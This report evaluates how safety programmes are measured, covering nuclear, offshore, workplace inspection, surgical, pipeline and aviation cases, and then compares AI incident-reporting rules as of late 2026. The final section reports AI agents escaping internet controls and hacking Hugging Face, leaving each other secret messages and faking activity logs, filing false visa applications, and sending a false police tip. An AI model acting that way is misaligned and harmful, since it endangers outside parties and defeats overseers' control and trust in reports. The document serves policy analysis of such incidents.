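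The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wanted inspectors to stop accepting trigger values, and the NRC later changed its inspection guidance accordingly. The committee also pointed out in its letter on the evaluation, *Draft Report, "Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule"* (2000), that the NRC could check the reduction in risk only because it had set an expectation when it issued the rule. The evaluation recommended that new regulations or their supporting documents include quantitative objectives. However, the usefulness of such an objective depends on the quality of the model behind it.

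### What Fukushima showed about the models

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high knocked out most of the external and internal power systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and the site was without grid power for more than a week. The US rule did not apply in Japan, so the accident did not test it. But an American plant that could cope without power for only four or eight hours would have been in serious trouble in the same situation.

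The NRC warned in its own evaluation that restoring grid power could take 28 hours after a tornado and up to four and a half days after a hurricane. It relied partly on extra generators at the most exposed plants, and on operators shutting down reactors before a hurricane arrived. It also found that some of the extra generators could fail in a blackout because they needed other power supplies. Even so, it concluded that the industry as a whole needed no further action on blackouts.

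Good average reliability also gives little protection against a flood. If two diesel generators each have an independent 5% chance of failing, both will fail in an average of one emergency in 400, but seawater that covers both will almost certainly make them fail together, however well they did in tests.

The rule could still have reduced the risk from the blackouts that the models covered by as much as they estimated, even if the remaining risk was higher than the NRC thought. For example, if the models missed floods with a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance per year of causing core damage, the average risk after the rule would have been 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the NRC's figure, but the rule would still have reduced risk by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

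In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without their permanently installed AC power sources. The NRC (2019) then made this a general regulation. The new requirement doesn't depend on an estimate of how soon power will return.

### Do the indicators predict accidents?

Norway's survey can't show whether less serious incidents track major accidents, because by Havtil's definition the country's offshore installations have had no major accidents since 1990. Havtil has to assume, for example, that minor structural damage and the most serious structural failures rise and fall together.

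Researchers have instead tested whether surveys of *safety climate*, roughly how seriously workers think their workplace takes safety, can predict leaks. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) covered 2,188 respondents on 28 offshore installations belonging to one company. Installations with worse scores had more leaks over the next 12 months. Those leaks can't have caused the bad scores, because the survey came first. But an installation with old pipes might have had leaks and unhappy workers for years, and 28 installations are too few to rule out many explanations of this kind.

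Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 49,500 responses from eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, but found only "some support" for the idea that safety climate and working conditions predict leaks and spills. Payne et al. (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, point out that most studies in injury research compare safety climate with injuries or behaviour from before the survey, so accidents could have caused the low scores. They add that studies that measured safety climate first have also found a link.

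These studies measured leaks or injuries, not disasters. No published study seems to have tested whether sites with better scores on the four API tiers later had fewer disasters, and such a test would be very hard to do. If a refinery with poor scores had a serious explosion once every 1,000 years on average, and one with good scores had them half as often, a study would need about 46,000 years of refinery operation in each group to detect the difference.

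So for now, the case for most of these indicators depends on understanding how accidents happen. It is fairly strong for gas leaks, because gas has to escape before it can explode outside a pipe. If leaks of every size become half as common and the chance of ignition stays the same, these explosions should also halve. The case is weaker for overdue inspections or survey scores, which are several steps further from an explosion.

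### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator that predicts accidents may stop doing so when people are rewarded for improving it. This is often called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If a plant pays its managers to reduce the number of times relief valves open, the managers could improve the pressure controls, but they could also set the valves to open at a higher pressure, which would lower the Tier 3 count and make an explosion more likely.

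Under the station blackout rule, a plant that committed to the higher diesel reliability target could qualify for a shorter coping time and avoid expensive modifications. Some operators then left maintenance outages or support equipment failures out of their reliability calculations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards blamed inconsistent NRC guidance and did not accuse anyone of cheating. But an operator that followed the most convenient guidance could report meeting the target when it had not, and the committee warned that this was eroding some of the rule's safety benefits.

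The NRC has its own stake in the scores, because one of its stated performance goals is to prevent precursors of high safety significance. Its own staff calculate the scores, but it publishes the final analyses, so outsiders can check how the scores were reached.

Havtil looks for this kind of distortion by asking offshore workers in a survey whether they feel pressure not to report injuries or incidents that could "mess up the statistics". Respondents reported less pressure in 2025 than in 2023, although they accounted for only about a quarter of the hours worked. Havtil also checks its injury figures against other information. It recorded 208 offshore injuries in 2025 but had not received the official form for 60% of them, including 12 of the 23 serious ones.

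## What have the best evaluations of safety programmes found?

Safety programmes usually start everywhere at once, or at the sites with the worst records, which leaves evaluators without a fair comparison. Workplace inspections are the main exception, because inspectors can visit only a small fraction of the workplaces they oversee, and some regulators have chosen which ones by lottery. An inspection is a broad fix in which the inspector walks through the site looking for hazards, and the employer must correct any violations and may be fined.

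### California's random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones, all with a single site and at least ten employees. They matched each inspected firm with the available uninspected firm closest in size in the same industry and region.

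Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls (95% interval about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). The paper's abstract gives these intervals on a logarithmic scale, so its figures look a little different. The larger fall in costs may mean that inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, but the intervals overlap, and a few expensive claims can change the total substantially.

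The researchers counted workers' compensation claims because they did not trust employers' own injury logs for this purpose. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often order a firm to keep a fuller log, which raises the share of injuries it reports. Inspections don't change what a firm has to record for compensation claims. He gave the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator, OSHA, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few of them for poor records.

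According to Levine, the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no economic harm, though their data couldn't rule out a fall in sales of up to 8%.

Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The Department of Labor reviewed the study, classed it as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew them from, so they had to find the controls themselves. Some controls may have been firms that Cal/OSHA selected but inspectors decided not to visit. If inspectors tended to skip the safer firms, the controls would be a little too safe and the study would understate the benefit. If they skipped firms that were hard to deal with, the study could overstate it. The two groups had similar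 injury levels and trends before the inspections, so a large bias seems unlikely.

### The federal lottery

OSHA also selected workplaces for inspection at random, on a larger scale, and this time the researchers knew which eligible sites had not been selected. Each year its Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect every site on its list, software randomly selected which ones it would inspect.

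Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped to fund the research, summarised the first results, which covered 13,251 sites in the lottery between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes. Injuries that led to days off work fell by 3% at the sites chosen for inspection, compared with those not chosen, over the year of the lottery and the next three.

That 3% includes sites that OSHA chose but never inspected, about a fifth of those it chose. Researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* estimate. The uninspected sites are included because the lottery made the two groups alike only as wholes. If inspectors missed the sites that were about to close, for instance, removing those sites from one group and not the other would bias the comparison. Dividing 3% by the share of chosen sites that were inspected, 0.8, gives the effect on inspected sites, about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries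 per inspection.

The p-value was 0.07, which means that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures called the findings highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

This large trial gave only a borderline result because injury counts at workplaces of very different sizes vary far more than the Poisson model allows. Under that model, a study needs about 12,600 expected injuries in each group to detect a 3.5% reduction (see the section on rare events). The chosen sites had more than that in a single year, at an average of more than four serious injuries each.

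### How 3% became 9%

The same three researchers later published the federal study as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Their main finding was that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), they compared this with the 9.4% fall in California and concluded that the benefits of inspections are widespread.

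The lottery result itself had hardly changed. In the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues give the effect of being chosen as a fall of about 3.4%. The published paper follows sites for a year longer than the first analysis did, and its standard error implies a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual threshold. (The interval runs from almost nothing to a fall of about 7%.) Most of the jump to 9% seems to come from a correction for control sites that OSHA inspected later. The appendix shows how quickly the difference between the groups shrank:

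| Calendar years after the lottery year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sites inspected so far | 18% | 73% | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Other sites inspected so far | 0% | 6% | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 18 | 67 | 59 | 54 | 50 |

On average over the five years, the chosen sites were only about 50 percentage points more likely to have had an inspection. If that difference reduced injuries by 3.4%, a difference of 100 points would reduce them by about 7%. This calculation is cruder than the published one, which presumably also depends on how it treats the timing of the visits, but it shows why the estimate rises well above 4%.

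The 3% is the effect of being chosen for inspection, whether or not a visit follows, so it is the relevant figure for a regulator deciding whether to add sites to its inspection list. An employer wondering whether an inspection makes a workplace safer would need the 9%, which estimates the effect of an actual visit. The 9% is also less certain in absolute terms. If the uncertainty grows in proportion to the estimate, the true effect of an inspection could be anywhere from almost zero to about 18%, so the close match with California's 9.4% is partly luck.

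The two studies also covered different kinds of workplace, which is another reason to expect their results to differ. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average, while for most of the period the federal survey covered only sites with at least 40. The federal sites were also unusually dangerous. For every 100 full-time workers, those on OSHA's top-priority list averaged 12.8 injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer, compared with 2.3 in private industry as a whole.

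The federal study also had to rely on employers' own injury reports, the kind of data Levine had avoided in California. Johnson and colleagues checked whether better record-keeping had hidden some of the benefit by excluding every site that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, and the estimated effect of being chosen rose slightly, to about 4%. The check is imperfect because inspections can lead to citations (7% of the chosen sites had one, compared with 4% of the others), so excluding those sites makes the groups a little less comparable. Employers might also report fewer injuries after an inspection to avoid another one, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

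The researchers took unusual care not to choose an analysis because it gave favourable results. They posted their plan publicly in 2015. Before looking at which sites had actually won the lottery, they ran 500 simulated lotteries and chose the statistical model that most reliably showed no effect where there was none. They revised the plan in 2016 to correct mistakes and to extend the follow-up from three years to four.

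They also tested whether the threat of an inspection was enough to improve safety. Sites just above the cutoff for OSHA's lists were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than sites just below it. Among sites that OSHA didn't inspect, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA didn't tell sites they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so most managers probably didn't know that an inspection had become more likely.

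Inspections also seem to help some sites much more than others. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the sites where they were likely to help most. It could have done nearly as well by choosing the sites likely to have the most injuries in future. OSHA instead relied on injury rates from two years earlier, which partly reflected bad luck. These estimates come from a model trained on past data, and OSHA would have to try the new approach to test them.

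### Other studies of inspections

A separate trial of the same federal programme found no significant effect on injuries or later violations. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reported on 2,520 worksites. In 2011, some received a letter warning them about their high injury rates, some received the letter and an inspection, and the rest received neither.

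The trial does not show that inspections are ineffective. Together with a second analysis based on OSHA's cutoffs, it could rule out only a fall in injuries of more than 40% from inspections, or more than 22% from letters. Earlier research had suggested an effect of about 3% for inspections, which the trial was too imprecise to detect. Peto and colleagues say that it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier findings.

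Without a lottery, researchers can compare sites with injury counts just above a regulator's cutoff for inspection with sites just below it, since the two groups should be very similar. Li and Singleton (2017) used this method in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and estimated that inspections under the federal programme prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers. This estimate is larger than the one from the lottery, but it applies only to sites near the cutoff.

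More recent work provides weaker evidence about injuries. *Building Safer Sites* (2025) matched construction inspections that followed a complaint with similar inspections that did not, and compared incidents at the same sites over the next 90 days. Incidents were 17.3% less likely after the complaint-driven inspections, which the paper presents as evidence that these inspections prevent incidents. But both groups had inspections, so the study can't show what an inspection achieves compared with none. Matching also can't account for unrecorded differences between sites. For example, sites where workers feel able to complain may be better run in other ways.

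Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that OSHA fined after an inspection with similar plants that it inspected but didn't fine. He measured jobs and closures, not injuries. Plants with fines above $100 per worker became about 70% more likely to close. A closed plant has no injuries, so evaluators who don't check for closures could mistake them for safety improvements. In California, slightly fewer inspected firms than controls had closed by 2006 (4.4% against 5.6%), so closures don't explain the result there.

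### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist in several ways, with very different results. The operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested a one-page checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The results attracted a lot of attention, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

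The differences were too large to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group. Hospitals that volunteer for such studies are usually keen to improve, and staff may take more care when researchers are recording what happens to every patient.

Urbach and colleagues then studied a whole population in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared the outcomes of more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

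The Ontario study's interval for the odds of death runs from a cut of 20% to a rise of 3%. This rules out a fall close to the one Haynes and colleagues saw, but it doesn't show that the checklist was useless. The Ontario hospitals had roughly 780 deaths in the earlier period. By the method in the section on rare events, the study would have needed about 1,850 to have a good chance of detecting a true cut of 9%, the size it observed. If the checklist really prevents one surgical death in eleven, it is well worth the two minutes it takes.

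Researchers and surgeons have offered several explanations for why the two studies' results differed. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed there because many teams weren't really using it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but a nurse can tick every box without the team stopping to talk. The eight hospitals in the first study had trained local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas Ontario required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, which gave them an incentive to complete the form. Ontario's patients also had a much lower risk of death to begin with, and some of its hospitals may already have been doing many of the checks.

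Leape's explanation is plausible, but advocates could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. If they call a checklist "properly used" only where patients did well, no study could count against it. Researchers can test the explanation by first measuring how teams use the checklist, and only then looking at what happens to the patients.

Two later studies suggest that a carefully introduced checklist does help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, at different times and in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been chance. The random order is a strength, but with only five specialties, one that was improving anyway could have affected the result considerably.

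In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist, with coaching. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that, between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals, while it went from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other 44. The trends in the two groups had been similar before the programme.

Completing a safety programme is itself a sign of success, which can bias the comparison. Levine warned Congress about an extreme version of this problem in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. Firms need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. He imagined 100 firms adopting the programme's methods and supposed that the methods have no effect. Some of those firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only they can join,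 so the methods will appear to have worked for the members. South Carolina's programme didn't select hospitals by their death rates, so the bias should be much smaller there, but a hospital that finishes a demanding voluntary programme is probably better managed than one that drops out.

### Gas pipelines

Evaluators of industry-wide programmes usually have little more than yearly counts. Since 2004, US rules have required companies with gas transmission pipelines to run an *integrity management* programme on stretches where a rupture would threaten many people. The companies must inspect these stretches for defects such as corrosion and cracks, repair what they find and inspect again at least every seven years.

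The NTSB reviewed the programme after three large accidents, including the 2010 explosion in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people. Its study, *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), found that failures from corrosion and from faulty pipe and welds had stayed low in the areas covered by the rules. But it found no evidence that total incidents there had declined. Nationally, significant incidents rose slowly until 2004 and then levelled off.

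These findings are consistent if the programme reduces incidents from the causes it was designed to address. An inspection tool that travels through a pipe can find corrosion, but it can't stop a contractor from hitting the pipe with a digger. The levelling-off might also be a benefit of the programme, if incidents would otherwise have kept rising. The NTSB could not establish this, because the rules took effect nationwide and left no similar pipelines without them for comparison.

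The data were also poor for this purpose because the rules created the category of high-consequence areas, so there was no good record of how many incidents these areas had before. The counts are also small. If such areas had ten incidents a year, regulators would need about 22 years of data before the rules and 22 years after them to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction. After ten years, they would probably find "no evidence of a decline" whether the programme did nothing or prevented a quarter of incidents.

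### Gas leaks in the North Sea

Offshore leaks are more frequent, and Norway's campaign against them has produced a more informative data series. In 2003 the Norwegian oil industry set out to halve the number of oil and gas leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms per second from the 2000–2002 average. More than half of these leaks happened while people were working on the equipment, for example when somebody opened a flange on a pipe still under pressure. The campaign therefore concentrated on how crews isolate equipment and check each other's work.

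The number of such leaks fell from roughly 40 a year at the start of the decade to 10 in 2007. It then rose to around 15 in each of the next three years. The industry started a second campaign, and in 2012 there were six.

The fall from about 40 to about 15 is much too large to be luck, and one bad year can't account for it because the baseline covers three years. The rise after 2007 may mean that attention had slipped, as many people in the industry thought, or that 2007 was a lucky year. If the real rate had been steady from 2007 to 2010, there would have been about a 16% chance of a count as low as 10 in 2007.

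Britain chose a worse baseline for its target to reduce offshore oil and gas releases. The offshore regulator, HSE, counted 61 major and significant releases in 2008/09 and 85 in 2009/10. The industry then promised to halve all reportable releases from their 2009/10 level within three years, and fell just short. Simply returning to the 2008/09 level would have cut major and significant releases by 28%. The fall in total releases was large enough that some of the progress was probably real, but the high baseline made the target easier to reach.

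Neither country had a comparison group, and both campaigns coincided with other changes, including new equipment and pressure from regulators. The Norwegian case is still fairly persuasive, because the campaign targeted a well-understood cause of most of the leaks, and the number of leaks fell quickly and by a large amount.

### The 83% fall in airline risk

The most impressive figure concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed in the late 1990s. Its goal was to cut the risk of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80% in ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration says that the *fatality risk* fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

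Fatality risk here means roughly the chance of being killed on a randomly chosen flight. Analysts add up the fraction of people on board killed in each crash, then divide by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a quarter counts as 0.25, so those two crashes in ten million flights would give a risk of 1.25 in ten million. A crash doesn't count for more because the plane was large or full.

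The 83% is therefore a before-and-after comparison of a small number of crashes. A fall from six total losses in one period to one in the next, with the same number of flights in each, is also 83%. If the risk had not changed, there would be a 6% chance of the seven losses splitting at least that favourably. The result also depends on when the period ends. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people.

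The years since then are better evidence that flying had become safer. After Buffalo, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person until the collision over the Potomac River in January 2025. Such crashes happened at least once a year on average in the 1990s, and at that rate the chance of going almost 16 years without one would be less than one in a million.

How much of this was due to the team is unclear, and the Federal Aviation Administration also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. To estimate the team's contribution, its experts went through past accidents and judged how likely each proposed measure would have been to prevent each one, then adjusted for how many aircraft would have the measure. If a warning system would probably have prevented 80% of crashes into mountains and half the fleet had it, they would credit it with preventing 40% of them.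 This is a good way to decide what to install first. As evidence of what happened, it has the same weakness as the NRC's calculations for the station blackout rule, because the estimated benefit comes from the experts' assumptions.

### What the measurable programmes have in common

The largest claimed effect, in aviation, has the weakest evidence for what caused it, while the best-designed trial, of workplace inspections, found an effect of 3%. Airliner crashes, unlike workplace injuries, are too rare to study in a trial, so this contrast doesn't show that inspections work less well than airline safety programmes.

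The people who run a safety programme control some of what makes its effect measurable. Norway's leak campaign addressed the cause of most of the leaks it counted. The pipeline rules dealt with corrosion and bad welds, but the NTSB looked for their benefit in a total that also included incidents caused by digging and operating mistakes. A company that fixes one cause of incidents should count the incidents with that cause separately, as well as the total.

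Programmes also had clearer effects when someone made sure people carried them out. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance with the checklist and saw little change, while the hospitals that trained and coached their teams did better. This is only a pattern across a few studies, and most of the coached hospitals had volunteered.

The inspection trials were possible because regulators had already used lotteries to ration their visits and other agencies had collected the data. The project summary, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, puts the cost of the federal study at about $153,000. Arnold Ventures puts the cost of one inspection at about $3,400, so the whole evaluation cost about as much as 45 of the thousands of inspections OSHA made under the programme.

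Regulators have seldom taken such opportunities. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2016) audited whether OSHA could show that its special programmes for high-hazard industries improved safety. Earlier audits by the same office had found that OSHA couldn't show whether reducing employers' penalties encouraged them to improve, and lacked evidence that state-run safety programmes were effective.

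## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Researchers studying workplace inspections could count injuries because employers already had to record them under common legal definitions. AI developers had no comparable duty before August 2025. Lawmakers have since defined reportable incidents in several ways, so a developer may have to report to the European Union an event that California's law doesn't cover.

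### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, defined as those trained with more than a set amount of computation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in late 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models passed that threshold, and it pointed out that models below it can also be risky. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

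New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as similar to California's law, but the reporting deadline is shorter. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, her office said the deadline was 72 hours. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says the law also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

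The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. OpenAI signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The US has no general federal AI law. The October guidance is voluntary, and its title uses "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the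 task force called reporting a national security duty but named no penalty and no way of monitoring compliance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

OpenAI's own policy, announced on 16 September, covers *misalignment*, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, staff report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company's disclosure targets are 6 and 12 business days.

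The last row of the table gives the long-standing rules for American nuclear plants.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury in certain cases, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or similar for urgent cases | Not covered, apart from some deception | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
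| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State agency | Mostly not covered | Annual report by the state |
| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cyber breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | EU AI Office and national authorities | Only as background to an incident | No |
| US guidance (voluntary) | Control incident | None for voluntary reports | NIST and NSA, plus the affected parties | Voluntary reports | Encouraged where appropriate |
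| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediate | Federal officials and those harmed | Not specified | No general rule |
| OpenAI's policy | Misalignment that senior staff judge worth disclosing | Targets of 6 and 12 business days | The public | Can include harmless events | Yes |
| US nuclear plants | Emergencies, unplanned shutdowns, serious faults in safety systems | 1, 4 or 8 hours for urgent notices, 60 days for a written report | NRC | Many are covered | Yes, with some security exceptions |

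The state and EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company with weak monitoring can meet every deadline while failing to detect most of its incidents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

Governments also disagree about how much a company should find out before it reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some want a deep analysis while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He did not commit to a deadline for telling governments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Fast reports are better for the people affected, but some will turn out to be wrong. Anyone compiling statistics from them should wait for the final classification, because investigators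 will have removed false alarms from the older months but not yet from the newest ones.

### What counts as a control incident

The most precise definitions are in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). An event is a *control incident* if it meets all of these conditions:

- One or more AI agents took significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
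- The actions compromised a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed that measure to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not result in one.

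Suppose an agent assigned to test a copy of a company's payroll website finds a password for the real one. If it logs in and changes a salary, that is a control incident. If it tries the password but a network filter blocks the attempt, that is probably a near miss, though a strict reader could argue that the attempt already broke the implied limits of the task.

The definition excludes harm that a user asks for. The agencies also treat an action as instructed, and so exclude it, if it results from a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent reads, such as a web page, or if someone deliberately built or altered the model to misbehave on cue. The definition also excludes ordinary mistakes within the limits of the task, such as a wrong answer to a medical question. If hackers steal a model, that is a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident,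 because the AI system is the target of the harm, not its source. However, a developer can't exclude a case just because the agent exploited a mistake in the operator's own settings.

Excluding prompt injections is reasonable if the aim is to study how agents behave on their own, but it makes trends harder to interpret. Suppose a developer's agents break their limits in ten serious events each year. In the first year, investigators trace four of these to prompt injection, which leaves six control incidents. The next year they get better at detecting prompt injection and trace six, which leaves four. Control incidents fall by a third, although agents broke their limits just as often. Publishing the totals with and without the excluded events would avoid the problem.

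Developers also have to decide what is "significant". The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common severity scale as future work. Until they produce one, any difference between two developers' counts may be partly due to their criteria.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as one occurrence. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and most people would call that one incident. Anthropic's 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, could be one incident, two or 20. The security executive cited earlier for his count of about 30 disclosed actions also gave his own tally of more than 80 in the same TechRadar article. The larger tally included other documented cases, but some of the difference may come from using a different unit of counting.

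### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

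SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tampers with them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
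3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near a billion dollars, so the first three categories fairly clearly don't apply. The officials' case is weaker on the fourth. OpenAI's evaluations were meant to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the evaluation organisation METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The state could reply that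 the behaviour didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Snow's comments came about two weeks before METR published its findings.

The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but this doesn't prove that it had to. The main model involved was an unreleased internal research model, and a cautious company may report when it isn't sure that the rules apply.

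So the same attack counts toward the EU's total but not California's. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. California's first annual summary could therefore show few incidents or none for a summer in which several companies' agents broke into outside systems. The EU's rules also have gaps. The Next Web gives the example of a disused wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts. The posts caused no clear security breach or measurable harm, so the episode doesn't fit the code's categories, but it could well be a control incident under the American definition.

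Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other changes, how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legal threshold for reporting won't change unless legislators act on the recommendations. If they do, the state's count of reported incidents will probably jump in the first year, regardless of any change in safety.

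### Exposure and follow-up

None of the AI regimes appears to require developers to report exposure, so if California received twice as many reports in 2028 as in 2027, officials couldn't tell whether the incident rate had risen.

Nuclear plants report how many hours each reactor runs, and the NRC uses these figures to calculate unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours, roughly a year of operation. A reactor with three unplanned shutdowns in 8,400 hours has a rate of 2.5. A rate above 3 takes the plant out of the green band and normally leads to more inspection.

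California could get similar figures without building a new reporting system. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Legislators could require these summaries to include the number of agent tasks, split between training, evaluation and other use. The categories would need to match those in the incident reports, because a breach during an evaluation is weak evidence of the breach rate in ordinary use.

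Neither state law appears to require anyone to check whether a fix worked. The EU code goes further by requiring a developer to describe its response to an incident, update the authorities at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But the code doesn't require a later check of whether similar incidents became rarer.

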